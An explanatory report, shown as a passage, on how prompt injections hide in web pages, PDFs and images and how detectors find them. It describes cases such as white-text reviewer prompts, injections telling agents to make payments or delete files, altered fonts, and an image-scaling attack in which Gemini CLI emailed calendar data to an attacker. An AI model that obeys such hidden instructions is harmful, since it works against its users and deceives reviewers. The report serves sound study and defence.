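Most of what remained fell into four harmless or mildly manipulative groups. Some instructions were pranks, such as an invisible request that assistants change their tone. Others were guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context. A third group tried to make assistants promote the site's business, in at least one case with a long prompt that seemed to come from automated marketing software. The fourth tried to keep AI agents out, usually by asking, but in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading.

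Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on the user's machine. Most of these attempts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google considered the deletion example it published unlikely to work. In 2025, security researchers had published more advanced methods for stealing data, but Google saw no significant use of them. Google's scan supports the findings of Khodayari and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent evidence because both examined the same public archive.

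The number of pages Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the best available evidence of a trend, but it's hard to interpret because Google didn't publish the page counts. An increase from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, though one from 500 to 660 would be hard to explain that way. Each crawl also covers a somewhat different sample of pages, which could account for some of the change.

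A more recent scan looked only at headers. According to ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, researchers at Signals Corps examined more than 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites that send headers explicitly addressed to AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues had found header injections on 1,640 hosts in a much larger set of pages. Signals Corps counted all headers addressed to AI systems, only some of which tried to manipulate anyone, whereas the earlier count required a phrase typical of injection, so the two figures don't show a fivefold rise in eleven months.

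One of the headers came from AgentPwn, a research project and honeypot. It was worded as part of a security check and urged the visiting agent to run a program that would supposedly fix problems in the agent's configuration. The program was a legitimate scanner that reported weaknesses but did not automatically fix them. A criminal could write a similar header that names a harmful program, and a search for text telling agents to ignore earlier instructions might miss it.

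Security companies also collect examples through the products that protect their customers. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that 28.6% of the injections in its data were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were meant to destroy data. It did not estimate how many web pages are affected. Its examples include instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through a payment service. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if they seem serious, but the examples are specific enough for others to check.

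Unit 42 classified 37.8% of the injections as visible plain text, which seems to contradict the finding that nearly all of them are hidden. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because Khodayari and colleagues counted text as non-visible if a visitor had to scroll to reach it, and two of Unit 42's visible examples were in page footers. The collections also differ, since half of the instances in the academic study were in headers.

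The most elaborate case in Unit 42's report is a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it, hidden in many different ways, apparently in the hope that at least one would work. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a working ad reviewer.

Zscaler, another security company, documented two campaigns, one that posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and one that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. In a tally of pages, such a site counts the same as an abandoned blog, although far more agents may read it.

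### Why are most alarms false?

Most of Google's early matches were harmless because people who write about prompt injection have to quote it. Unit 42's report, for example, reproduces or describes a dozen real injections and opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. A phrase search would probably flag the report, and a classifier might also flag the opening note, because it is a real instruction to AI systems.

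Khodayari and colleagues' phrases produced 27,860 matches in the Common Crawl data, of which 12,075 (43%) were real. The share was lower among the matches that people reviewed, which excluded those in headers. The collection has 7,887 header instances, and at least 4,575 of them must have come from Common Crawl, because the other two services contributed only 3,312 instances in total. Excluding header matches, between 21% and 32% of the Common Crawl matches were real, depending on how many of the header instances came from Common Crawl.

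Detection is harder when a detector checks every page instead of only those with a suspicious phrase. Suppose it finds all 9,676 pages with injections and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the 1.2 billion clean ones. It would raise about 1.2 million false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms would be correct, even though it classifies about 99.9% of pages correctly.

The general rule is

share of alarms that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

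where p is the share of pages that hold an injection, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags. In the example, p is about 0.000008, s is 1 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.8%. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to be as small as p, or one false alarm in 124,000 clean pages. The result doesn't depend much on the exact number of injections. If the phrase search missed nine out of every ten affected pages, and the detector found those as well, still only about 7% of its alarms would be right.

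Published detectors are far from that level. BrowseSafe-Guard had a 1.4% false alarm rate in its makers' test. At that rate, it would raise about 17 million false alarms on the 1.2 billion pages. The real number could be lower, because the researchers made the harmless test pages by removing the injections from malicious ones, which may make them harder to classify than average pages.

The phrase search produced far fewer false alarms, with 15,785 false matches, or at most one for every 76,000 pages. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each alarm, checking all of its 27,860 matches takes about 230 hours, while checking 1.2 million false alarms takes 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. However, the phrase search misses every injection whose wording isn't on its list.

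This is why Google ran the phrase search, which takes little computation, before the language model. Nearly half of the phrase matches are real, so a detector can have a much higher false-alarm rate and still be useful. If it kept all 12,075 real matches and wrongly flagged 10% of the false ones, about 88% of the matches it flagged would be real. A rate of 10% is more realistic here than 0.1%, because the remaining clean pages are the articles and tutorials that most resemble an attack.

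An agent that checks each page before reading it has the same problem on a smaller scale. At 100 random pages a day, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt it about once every ten days, nearly always without cause. Users who see repeated false warnings may start to ignore them. If the agent works mainly on riskier sites, more of the alarms will be real.

### What could the scans have missed?

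The counts are lower bounds. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they may have missed injections that are not in English, disguise their wording or never state a command outright. They found that 99% of the instances tried to replace the model's current task, and concluded that attackers rarely bother with subtle persuasion, but the phrases they searched for are typical of attempts to replace the task. If the nursery's page included a sentence for AI systems to repeat, calling its saw the only one experts trust, it would match none of those phrases. This milder steering may well be more common than open commands, as it was in Common Crawl's study of llms.txt files.

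Khodayari and colleagues considered using a language model to read every page for meaning instead of matching phrases. However, they noted that processing a web-scale archive this way would be expensive, people would still need to check the results, and an injection might manipulate the model used to detect it.

These counts miss whatever Common Crawl's archive misses, such as cloaked pages and pages behind a login. Many of the places where agents handle messages or customer requests are behind a login. Google has announced a separate study of social media, where people have already observed injections.

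None of these surveys counted instructions held in images, so they don't estimate how common those are. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text and warn that this may understate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. A scan of Common Crawl is largely limited to text because the archive contains few images. At least one real page, the military glasses page in Unit 42's report, also used a script to draw hidden text as pixels, which a program could read only through OCR or the page's accessibility data.

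## How can a document show its reader one text and give software another?

Computers store each character as a numeric code, and a font supplies the shape shown on screen. People read the shapes, but text extractors and language models work from the codes. People and software can therefore receive different texts, even without the style rules that hide words on web pages.

Almost anyone can use some of these methods. A stranger who can only post in the plant nursery's comment box can still use unusual characters, because they are part of the comment's text. Altering a font or hiding words in the nursery's PDF planting guide requires control of the file.

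### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, covers more than 150,000 characters, and some of them are invisible. Persian spelling and many emoji need invisible characters that control how the characters around them join. Unicode also has invisible counterparts of the characters on an English keyboard, so a whole sentence can take up no space on the screen. Other characters look nearly identical but have different codes, such as the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а".

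Nicholas Boucher and colleagues described the problem in *Bad Characters* (2021), before chatbots became widespread. They misled translation systems and abusive-comment filters with text that looked unchanged to people but contained invisible characters, look-alike letters, or control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen.

Current chatbots may still receive the invisible codes. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a classroom trap that depends on this. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, and a student who copies the assignment into a chatbot copies the instruction too. If the student retypes the assignment instead, the chatbot doesn't receive the instruction.

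Look-alike letters mainly defeat text searches. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in research papers and asked GPT-4o to review them. GPT-4o followed one instruction in 93% of runs when it was spelled normally. When they replaced letters in its key words with look-alike Cyrillic ones, GPT-4o still followed it in 63 of 80 runs (79%), but a search for the normal spelling would miss those words.

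A defender can find invisible characters and look-alike letters by checking their character codes. Flagging every invisible character would produce many false alarms, because emoji and several writing systems use such characters. Long runs of invisible characters and single words that mix alphabets are better signals. A filter can also convert look-alike letters to one standard form before searching for suspicious phrases.

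### Fonts that draw the wrong letter

A font contains a table that links each character code to a shape. If somebody changes the table, the screen shows different text from what the file contains. In an example from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a font draws "m" as "h", "o" as "u", "d" as "m", "e" as "a" and "l" as "n", so a file that contains the word "model" displays "human".

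Checking the character codes doesn't help here because the file contains ordinary letters in an ordinary sentence. A suspicious reader can copy the passage into another program, which will display the same codes in its own font and reveal the difference. Few readers would think to do this with a line that looks like a copyright notice.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put such a line at the top of 898 papers from three AI conferences and tested 12 models on them. The line looked harmless, but its codes spelled out an instruction to give only a positive review. The three Gemini models raised the scores of 73% to 79% of the papers that each had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, depending on the model and the conference. On the same measure, GPT-5.4 raised the scores of 7% to 13% of papers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 9% to 13%.

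Some of those increases probably had nothing to do with the instruction. A small change in the input can change a model's score, and the experiment had no comparison group of papers with a harmless extra line. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be mostly such variation. The missing comparison group also makes it unclear whether the injection caused the drop in negative comments seen in 30% to 41% of these two models' reviews. The effect on the Gemini models is too large to be explained by such variation.

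The table compares checking a document's codes with comparing its text against the rendered page.

| Technique | What the file contains | Check of the codes | Comparison with the rendered page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Extra codes that draw nothing | Finds them | Finds hidden words, but may miss single characters |
| Look-alike letters | Letters from another alphabet | Finds words that mix alphabets | Often finds a difference, because OCR tends to return the familiar letter |
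| Altered font | Ordinary letters that spell another text | Finds nothing | Finds the difference |
| White, tiny or covered text | Ordinary letters | Finds nothing | Finds words missing from the page |

### Why a PDF can contain text that nobody sees

A PDF stores text as drawing instructions. It lists the character codes for each piece of text and separately gives the font, size, colour and position in which a viewer should draw them. A text extractor collects the codes and can ignore most of the rest.

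Most of the methods that hide text on web pages also work in PDFs. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) also lists two methods specific to PDFs: putting text in a layer that is switched off, and marking text as not to be drawn.

Software that makes scanned pages searchable usually places the recognised words over the picture as undrawn text, so that a reader can search and copy them. A filter that rejected every PDF with undrawn text would therefore block many harmless scans.

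Extractors also differ in which hidden text they return. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skipped text in switched-off layers and text beyond the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT could read both. A defender who checks a file with one extractor may therefore miss text that reaches a model through another.

### Text extraction and OCR on the same page

Suppose the nursery's planting guide is one page with a typed paragraph, a scanned table of planting depths, and an instruction in white text at the bottom for AI systems to recommend a pruning saw. A developer can either extract the text from the file or render the page and run OCR on the image.

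| Part of the page | Text extraction | Rendering followed by OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Typed paragraph | Exact words, though sometimes in the wrong order | The same words, with occasional misreadings |
| Scanned table | Nothing, unless the scan has a searchable text layer | The words and numbers |
| White line | An ordinary sentence | Nothing |
| A line in an altered font, if there were one | The sentence in the codes | The sentence on the page |

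OCR is safer than text extraction against hidden text, but it costs more because a model has to process a picture of every page, while text extraction needs only ordinary processor time. In early 2025, Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, put the cost of its OCR tool, olmOCR, at $190 per million pages, about 1/32 of the cost of using GPT-4o.

A product's name doesn't always show whether it reads a PDF's stored text or a picture of the page. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested what several tools returned from a PDF containing white text and tiny text. ChatGPT's web service and PyMuPDF, a text extractor, returned both. Mistral OCR also returned both when given the PDF, but not when given a picture of the page. Gemini's web service returned neither, which suggests it worked from pictures.

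In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that none of their six models detected white text in screenshots of two PDFs. This was only a spot check, but it agrees with Keuper's result.

According to *PubMed-OCR* (2026), PDFA, a collection of millions of PDFs from a 2021 crawl, largely excludes scanned pages because its makers took the text from the codes stored in the files. Any dataset made only by this kind of text extraction has the same weakness.

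Hugging Face's newer *FinePDFs* dataset (2025) combines the two methods. It contains about 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from PDFs in Common Crawl. Its makers turned to PDFs after largely using up the archive's web pages. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, they used a program called Docling to extract text directly and a model called RolmOCR to read PDFs that consist of images.

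This division saves money, but the files most likely to contain hidden text go to the cheaper method, direct extraction. If the nursery's owner typed the guide in a word processor, direct extraction could copy the white line into the dataset. Printing and scanning the guide would remove the line before OCR began.

### The prompts found in papers and CVs

In June 2025, searches of arXiv, a public server for research papers, found articles with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. A typical instruction, written in white text, was to give a positive review that mentioned no weaknesses. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed the cases, reported 18 such papers. Collu and colleagues note that top conferences had accepted some of the affected papers.

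Murray then searched Google for typical phrases and collected 113 files with hidden prompts. They consist of 65 CVs, 42 preprint files, three blog posts, two theses and a book chapter. The preprints include both PDF and HTML files, so some papers may appear twice. Nearly all the CVs contained instructions for the AI system to recommend the candidate or do something similar, but a few had prompts meant to derail it, for instance by asking for a story about cartoon characters.

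Murray searched for known wordings, so the collection can't show how common hidden prompts are. Most CVs go directly to employers and never appear online, so the search would have missed those too.

### Did the hidden prompts change the reviews?

Keuper ran the largest early test of whether such prompts work. He converted 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, an AI conference, to text and asked ten models to review them under three conditions. In the first, he added nothing. In the second, he put a sentence in front of each paper to praise it and request high scores. In the third, he used the sentence to criticise the paper and request low scores. The table gives the percentage of papers that received at least a "borderline accept" from six of the models.

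| Model | No added sentence | Praise | Criticism | Ratings not on the conference's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Most of the models that followed the added sentence were already very lenient without it compared with human reviewers, who gave positive ratings in 43% of cases. Mistral Medium's ratings were already 99% positive, so a test that only asked for praise would have made it look almost immune. Asking for criticism cut its positive ratings to zero.

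The added sentence had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. These models also gave many ratings that weren't on the conference's scale, and Keuper suggests that the sentence had little effect because they were poor at following instructions in general.

Collu and colleagues got a very different result from a small test of a prompt found in a real paper. They added it in white text to two papers that ICLR had rejected, and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each paper with the prompt and five without. One paper's average rating was 8.3 out of 10 without the prompt and 8.7 with it, while the other's was 8 in both cases. GPT-4o also continued to list weaknesses, despite the prompt's instruction not to.

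They also tested all five wordings that Lin had reported, using four different requests for a review. The wordings again had no measurable effect on the ratings (p = 0.83, far above the usual threshold of 0.05). An older and much longer hidden prompt did raise the ratings. Their own prompts raised the ratings further, partly by imitating the markers that chat software uses to separate instructions from other text. Defenders can look for those markers, since few documents other than papers about language models would contain them.

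GPT-4o's lenient scoring explains part of the difference. It gave two rejected papers about 8 out of 10, which left little room for higher scores, and Collu and colleagues didn't test whether a hostile prompt would lower them. The first test could also have missed a small effect because it used only five reviews of each version.

GPT-4o probably received the white text. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, white text in the PDF told it to judge the statement "1+2=3" false, and it did. That instruction was simple and specific. The prompts from real papers asked for a review without weaknesses, but the reviewer had asked for both strengths and weaknesses, so GPT-4o had to choose between conflicting requests.

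Keuper also delivered the sentence differently. He tested hidden text only to see whether the tools would return it. In the main experiment, he put the sentence directly before the converted paper, in the part of the input that normally comes from the user, so the models could easily have mistaken it for the reviewer's own opinion. His experiment is therefore a good test of how far one sentence can move a rating, but a less realistic test of an instruction inside a PDF.

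GPT-5-mini accepted 54% of papers without Keuper's praise and 100% with it, so it must have raised its ratings of at least 46% of them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it raised the scores of only 10% to 20% of its low-scoring papers after the injection. The model may have recognised their blunt command to ignore earlier instructions as an attack more easily than Keuper's ordinary praise. The position of the injected text in the input could also explain the difference.

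The choice of model matters at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash was easy to influence in both experiments, and the altered-font instruction raised 65% to 71% of the papers it had scored low to 8 or more. But Keuper's test suggests that Gemini's website read PDFs as pictures of their pages, which might have protected reviewers who uploaded papers there from white text. The evidence is mixed, because Collu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed hidden prompts in 43% of trials when they put several versions of the prompt on every page.

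### How PhantomLint compares the text with the page

Murray's detector, PhantomLint, checks PDFs and web pages in five steps for text that resembles an instruction to an AI system but doesn't appear on the rendered page.

1. It divides the document into small blocks of text. In a PDF, it first switches on hidden layers and enlarges the page area, so that text outside the normal edges is included.
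2. It compares the passages in each block with a list of ten typical phrases, such as a request to recommend accepting a paper. The comparison uses meaning as well as exact wording.
3. If a passage is suspicious, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the block, draws that area as a picture and runs OCR on it.
4. It lists the words that are in the block's text but missing from the OCR result.
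5. It raises an alarm if the suspicious passage overlaps with the missing words.

The detector reports only suspicious passages that OCR could not find. It doesn't flag an article that openly quotes a prompt injection, because OCR can read the quotation. This would exclude much of the harmless material that Google had to sort through in its scan. The detector also doesn't flag a faint footnote that OCR fails to read, because the footnote's text isn't suspicious.

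OCR can sometimes read text that people can't, such as very pale grey letters on white. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before it runs OCR.

The detector found the hidden prompt in all 26 test documents that Murray made, which covered every hiding method on his list. It also found all 113 real examples and flagged none of the six documents with visible prompts. Of 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it flagged three, all falsely (0.092%).

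The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the detector would do on new attacks, because Murray found most of the real examples by searching for phrases much like those on PhantomLint's list. An instruction with a different meaning, such as the nursery guide's white text about the pruning saw, might never reach the OCR step. His test of altered fonts used one that drew every character as a blank. A font that draws a different sentence should cause the same mismatch, but he didn't test one.

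The low false-alarm rate is more reliable because it was measured on thousands of ordinary papers. If one paper in 1,000 contained a hidden prompt and the detector found every one, about half of its alarms would be correct. The detectors for web pages would do far worse on the open web, where most of their alarms would be false.

Speed is a larger obstacle. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. At that rate, checking 25,000 conference submissions would take about 20 days on one laptop, though a conference could divide the work among many computers. The computing time would be much harder to justify for a training dataset with hundreds of millions of PDFs.

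A detector could also run OCR on every block before it judges the content. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) propose this in *ChatGPT*, along with a test of whether a model's review changes when the input changes slightly. Their design could find hidden text however it is worded, but it needs much more OCR than PhantomLint.

### What CrackedPDFs adds

Real hidden prompts are scarce, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated their own for *CrackedPDFs*. They made 4,983 one-page documents from 14 templates, such as invoices, worksheets and policy notices. From these they produced 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contained a hidden instruction. The harmless files included controls made from the same originals as the malicious ones, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a type of document.

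They also put all versions of a document in either the training set or the test set, never both. The table shows each detector's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 2,919 test files.

| Detector | What it reads | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made classifier | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees | PDF structure | 0.651 |
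| Combined detector | PDF structure and extracted text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

The word-frequency model's perfect score is misleading. The program that made the malicious files wrapped each instruction in a fixed marker, and the model had learned to recognise such traces. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the markers from the text given to the combined detector, and they don't count the word-frequency model's result as evidence.

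PromptGuard caught only 25.2% of the malicious files. It received the extracted text without colours, sizes or positions, so it could not detect whether the words were visible to a reader. The detectors that used only structure also did poorly, because harmless files can have unusual structure. These results support PhantomLint's approach of requiring both suspicious content and evidence that it was hidden.

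The combined detector missed two of the 973 malicious test files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4.0%). The published results imply that nearly all of those false alarms were among the 973 matched controls, so the detector flagged about 8% of them.

The detector did much worse on some hiding methods that were missing from its training data. When the instruction was in an acrostic, where the first letters of lines or words spell a message, the detector scored the malicious file higher than its matched control in only 42.4% of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The benchmark has no scanned pages, naturally occurring documents, or attackers who adapt to the detector, so the score of 0.960 is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on PDFs from the web.

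### Hidden prompts that catch reviewers

Conference organisers can use the same technique to find reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews. They hide an instruction in the paper to include a certain phrase in the review. A reviewer who reads the paper normally doesn't see the instruction, but one who uploads the PDF to a chatbot and copies the answer may submit the phrase.

Rao and colleagues developed a version that limits false accusations. The organisers choose the phrase at random for each paper, so a reviewer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's is no more likely to be falsely accused. When the phrase was an invented citation, it appeared in 98.6% of the generated reviews on average. Watermarks survived paraphrasing by another model in more than 94% of cases. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

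ICML used this method in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the conference hid two phrases in every submitted PDF, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. If an honest review happens to contain k phrases from a list of n, the chance that it contains the chosen pair is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For a review with ten listed phrases, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 320 million. Across roughly 80,000 reviews, the chance of at least one would be about 0.00025. Agarwal and colleagues calculated 0.0001 for the reviews they checked. People also inspected every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

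The check found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The conference removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing in exchange for having their own papers considered. The other 108 had no active submission linked to their reviewing duties.

The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was also public for nearly the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could have removed the text or rewritten the answer. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may have caught only the most careless cases.

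*IntraGuard* (2026) proposes placing a conference's hidden instructions deeper in the PDF's structure, because simple hidden text is easy to remove and a model may overlook it in a long paper. This would also produce more documents that a security filter should treat as suspicious. A hidden instruction from a conference looks much like one from a dishonest author, so a filter would need a list of approved instructions to tell them apart.

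## How can an image or a recording hold something people miss?

OCR on a rendered page protects against most hidden text in PDFs, but pictures can mislead a model in other ways. A person can miss something important in the same pixels the model reads. Words may be small or faint, or may appear only after software shrinks the picture. Tiny changes to the pixels may alter the model's answer without forming any words. Someone may also have edited the picture so that what it visibly shows is false.

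The table applies these four cases to the plant nursery's photograph of a pruned apple tree.

| Case | What a person sees | What the model receives | What OCR would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked text | The tree, with a label or faint line that few people read | The same picture, including the words | The words, unless they are very faint or distorted |
| Text that appears after processing | The tree, perhaps with a grainy patch | A smaller picture with readable words | Usually nothing in the original, but the words in the smaller copy |
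| Small pixel changes | The tree, perhaps with slight noise | Nearly the same picture, with values chosen to change the answer | Nothing |
| False fact | A tree with the cuts in the wrong place | The same false picture | Nothing, unless the edit changed written words |

### Words that people overlook

Hiding an instruction in an image doesn't always take special software. Somebody could write the instruction on a label, hang it from a branch and photograph the tree. Most people would look at the tree, but a vision-language model can also read the label.

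A model that can read an instruction doesn't always follow it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test with pictures of a tiger, some of which contained written instructions not to describe the picture or the animal. All the models could report the words, but only the larger ones, such as LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o, followed them correctly. These models are now old, and the result suggests that better models may be more exposed because they follow instructions better.

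DeepKeep (2026), a security company, says it put instructions in images in public code repositories. In one reported test, a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use. The developer had no particular reason to open the image, so the text didn't need to be very well hidden.

DeepKeep says GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are vulnerable. It said success rates varied between models but did not give them. The company sells protection against such attacks. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem.

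DeepKeep describes some of the text as white on a white background. A photograph has no character codes, so no model could recover letters that exactly match the background colour. The two colours must have differed slightly, unless the images were in a format that stores text as code, such as SVG.

Pale grey text with a brightness of 250 on a white background of 255 has a contrast ratio of about 1.04:1. Most people would miss it, but the difference in brightness is still in the file. A defender can reveal the text by stretching the contrast so that 250 becomes black and 255 stays white.

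DeepKeep also found that tilting or distorting the text was enough to defeat OCR-based scanners, while the models could still read it. If a filter's OCR is worse at reading than the model it protects, some instructions will pass the filter and reach the model. A defender could instead have a capable vision-language model with no access to tools transcribe each picture, and then check the transcript.

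### How shrinking a picture can change it

AI systems often shrink large pictures before a model processes them, because more pixels take more computing time and some models accept only certain sizes. Suppose the nursery's photograph is 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and an assistant reduces it to 512 by 512. Each pixel in the small picture then represents a block of 16 pixels in the original, four across and four down.

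The simplest method, *nearest neighbour*, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. The small picture depends on only 262,144 of the large picture's 4,194,304 pixels, or 6.25%. Someone who changed just those pixels could replace the entire small picture while leaving almost 94% of the large one unchanged.

Consider a block in which 15 pixels have a brightness of 200 and one is black, with a brightness of 0. To a viewer, the block looks light, perhaps with a tiny speck. If nearest neighbour copies the black pixel, the whole block becomes black. *Area scaling*, which averages all the pixels equally, gives

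(15 × 200 + 0) / 16 = 187.5

which is close to the original brightness. With area scaling, changing one pixel in the block can shift the result by at most 255/16, or about 16 levels. To turn a light block black, an attacker would have to darken all of it, and a viewer would probably notice.

Other common methods fall between these two. Bilinear scaling blends the four pixels nearest to each sampling point, and bicubic scaling blends 16 but gives some of them much more weight than others. Software libraries implement the same method differently, and some blur the picture first so that more pixels influence the result.

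The underlying problem is sampling. To record a regular pattern correctly, a program needs more than two samples per repetition. A program that keeps only every fourth pixel in a row can lose or distort any pattern that repeats more often than once every eight pixels. A fine pattern may turn into a coarser one that wasn't visible before, an effect called *aliasing*.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe the attack as an optimisation problem:

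minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Here S is the original picture, Δ is the change to its pixels, and T is the small picture the attacker wants. The first part minimizes the total change. The second requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within a small permitted error, ε, of T. The changed pixels must also stay between 0 and 255. The AI model doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size.

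### From training images to chatbots

Quiring and Rieck, then at TU Braunschweig in Germany, credit Xiao and colleagues with discovering the weakness, and used it to hide data poisoning. They added a black square to some of the pictures in a set of small images in ten categories, changed those pictures' labels, and trained an image classifier on the set. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the square to the attacker's chosen category. Changing 5% of the training pictures was enough to make the attack work almost every time.

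Quiring and Rieck then hid the square in larger pictures so that it appeared only when software reduced them from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32. The attack worked equally well. The large pictures still had some unusual noise where the square would appear, but they judged it would be hard to spot in a quick check.

Two existing detectors also failed to find the hidden squares. They shrank each picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. This can reveal an attack that replaces the whole picture, but a small square makes little difference to the overall comparison.

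Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) developed better tests in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. One test looks for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum (a description of the picture as a sum of waves). An attacker has to change the regularly spaced pixels that scaling reads, which leaves peaks at places a defender can predict if they know the scaling method. A second test examines the pixels themselves, for instance by using the ones that scaling ignores to estimate what the picture looked like before the attack.

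Both tests detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole small picture. When an attack changed only a small area, the frequency test detected 90% and the pixel test at least 75%. The frequency test failed against attackers who adapted to it, but the pixel test remained effective. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits applied the method to finished AI products, with a written instruction as the hidden picture. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists successful tests on these systems:

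- Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's console for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, which other programs use to send requests to the model
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. Shrinking the picture revealed an instruction, which the model followed by using Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker.

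For this to work, the user had to submit the attacker's picture, and the product had to shrink it in a way the attacker had anticipated. Trail of Bits identified each product's scaling method by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards and circles. The assistant also needed access to the calendar, a way to send email, and permission to make *tool calls* (requests for other programs to act) without asking the user. In the demonstration, Zapier's default configuration gave this permission for all of its tools.

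Even a careful user might not have seen the instruction. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that users of a command-line tool may never see the rescaled picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture, not the smaller version that the model received.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If a product has to shrink a picture, it should show the user the result, even in command-line tools and APIs. The company considers the strongest defence to be requiring explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive tool call. That seems right, because a preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and an agent may process hundreds of pictures unattended.

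Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer scaling method, although Quiring and colleagues describe one such method, area scaling, as provably effective. They differ partly because area scaling stops attacks that depend on ignored pixels but doesn't remove an instruction spread across many pixels.

### What did Google change?

Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in the default configuration, because a user first has to override safety settings, according to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary for investors. Trail of Bits says it used default settings, but those were the defaults for Zapier's connection. The two accounts can both be correct if setting up that connection changes Gemini CLI's safer default.

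Google's answer addresses the theft of calendar data but not the mismatch between the picture a user sees and the one the model receives. Trail of Bits also found that mismatch in products that involved no Zapier connection.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Gemini CLI now requires users to mark a folder as trusted before the program loads configuration files from it. The change fixed a flaw that let a planted configuration file run an attacker's code, but it doesn't address image scaling.

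### How far does a picture have to shrink?

A newer kind of image hides text without relying on pixels that the scaling method ignores. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work the shapes of letters into busy scenes such as woven fabric, leaves and striped shadows. The texture disguises the letters at full size, but shrinking the picture removes the fine texture and leaves the larger letter shapes.

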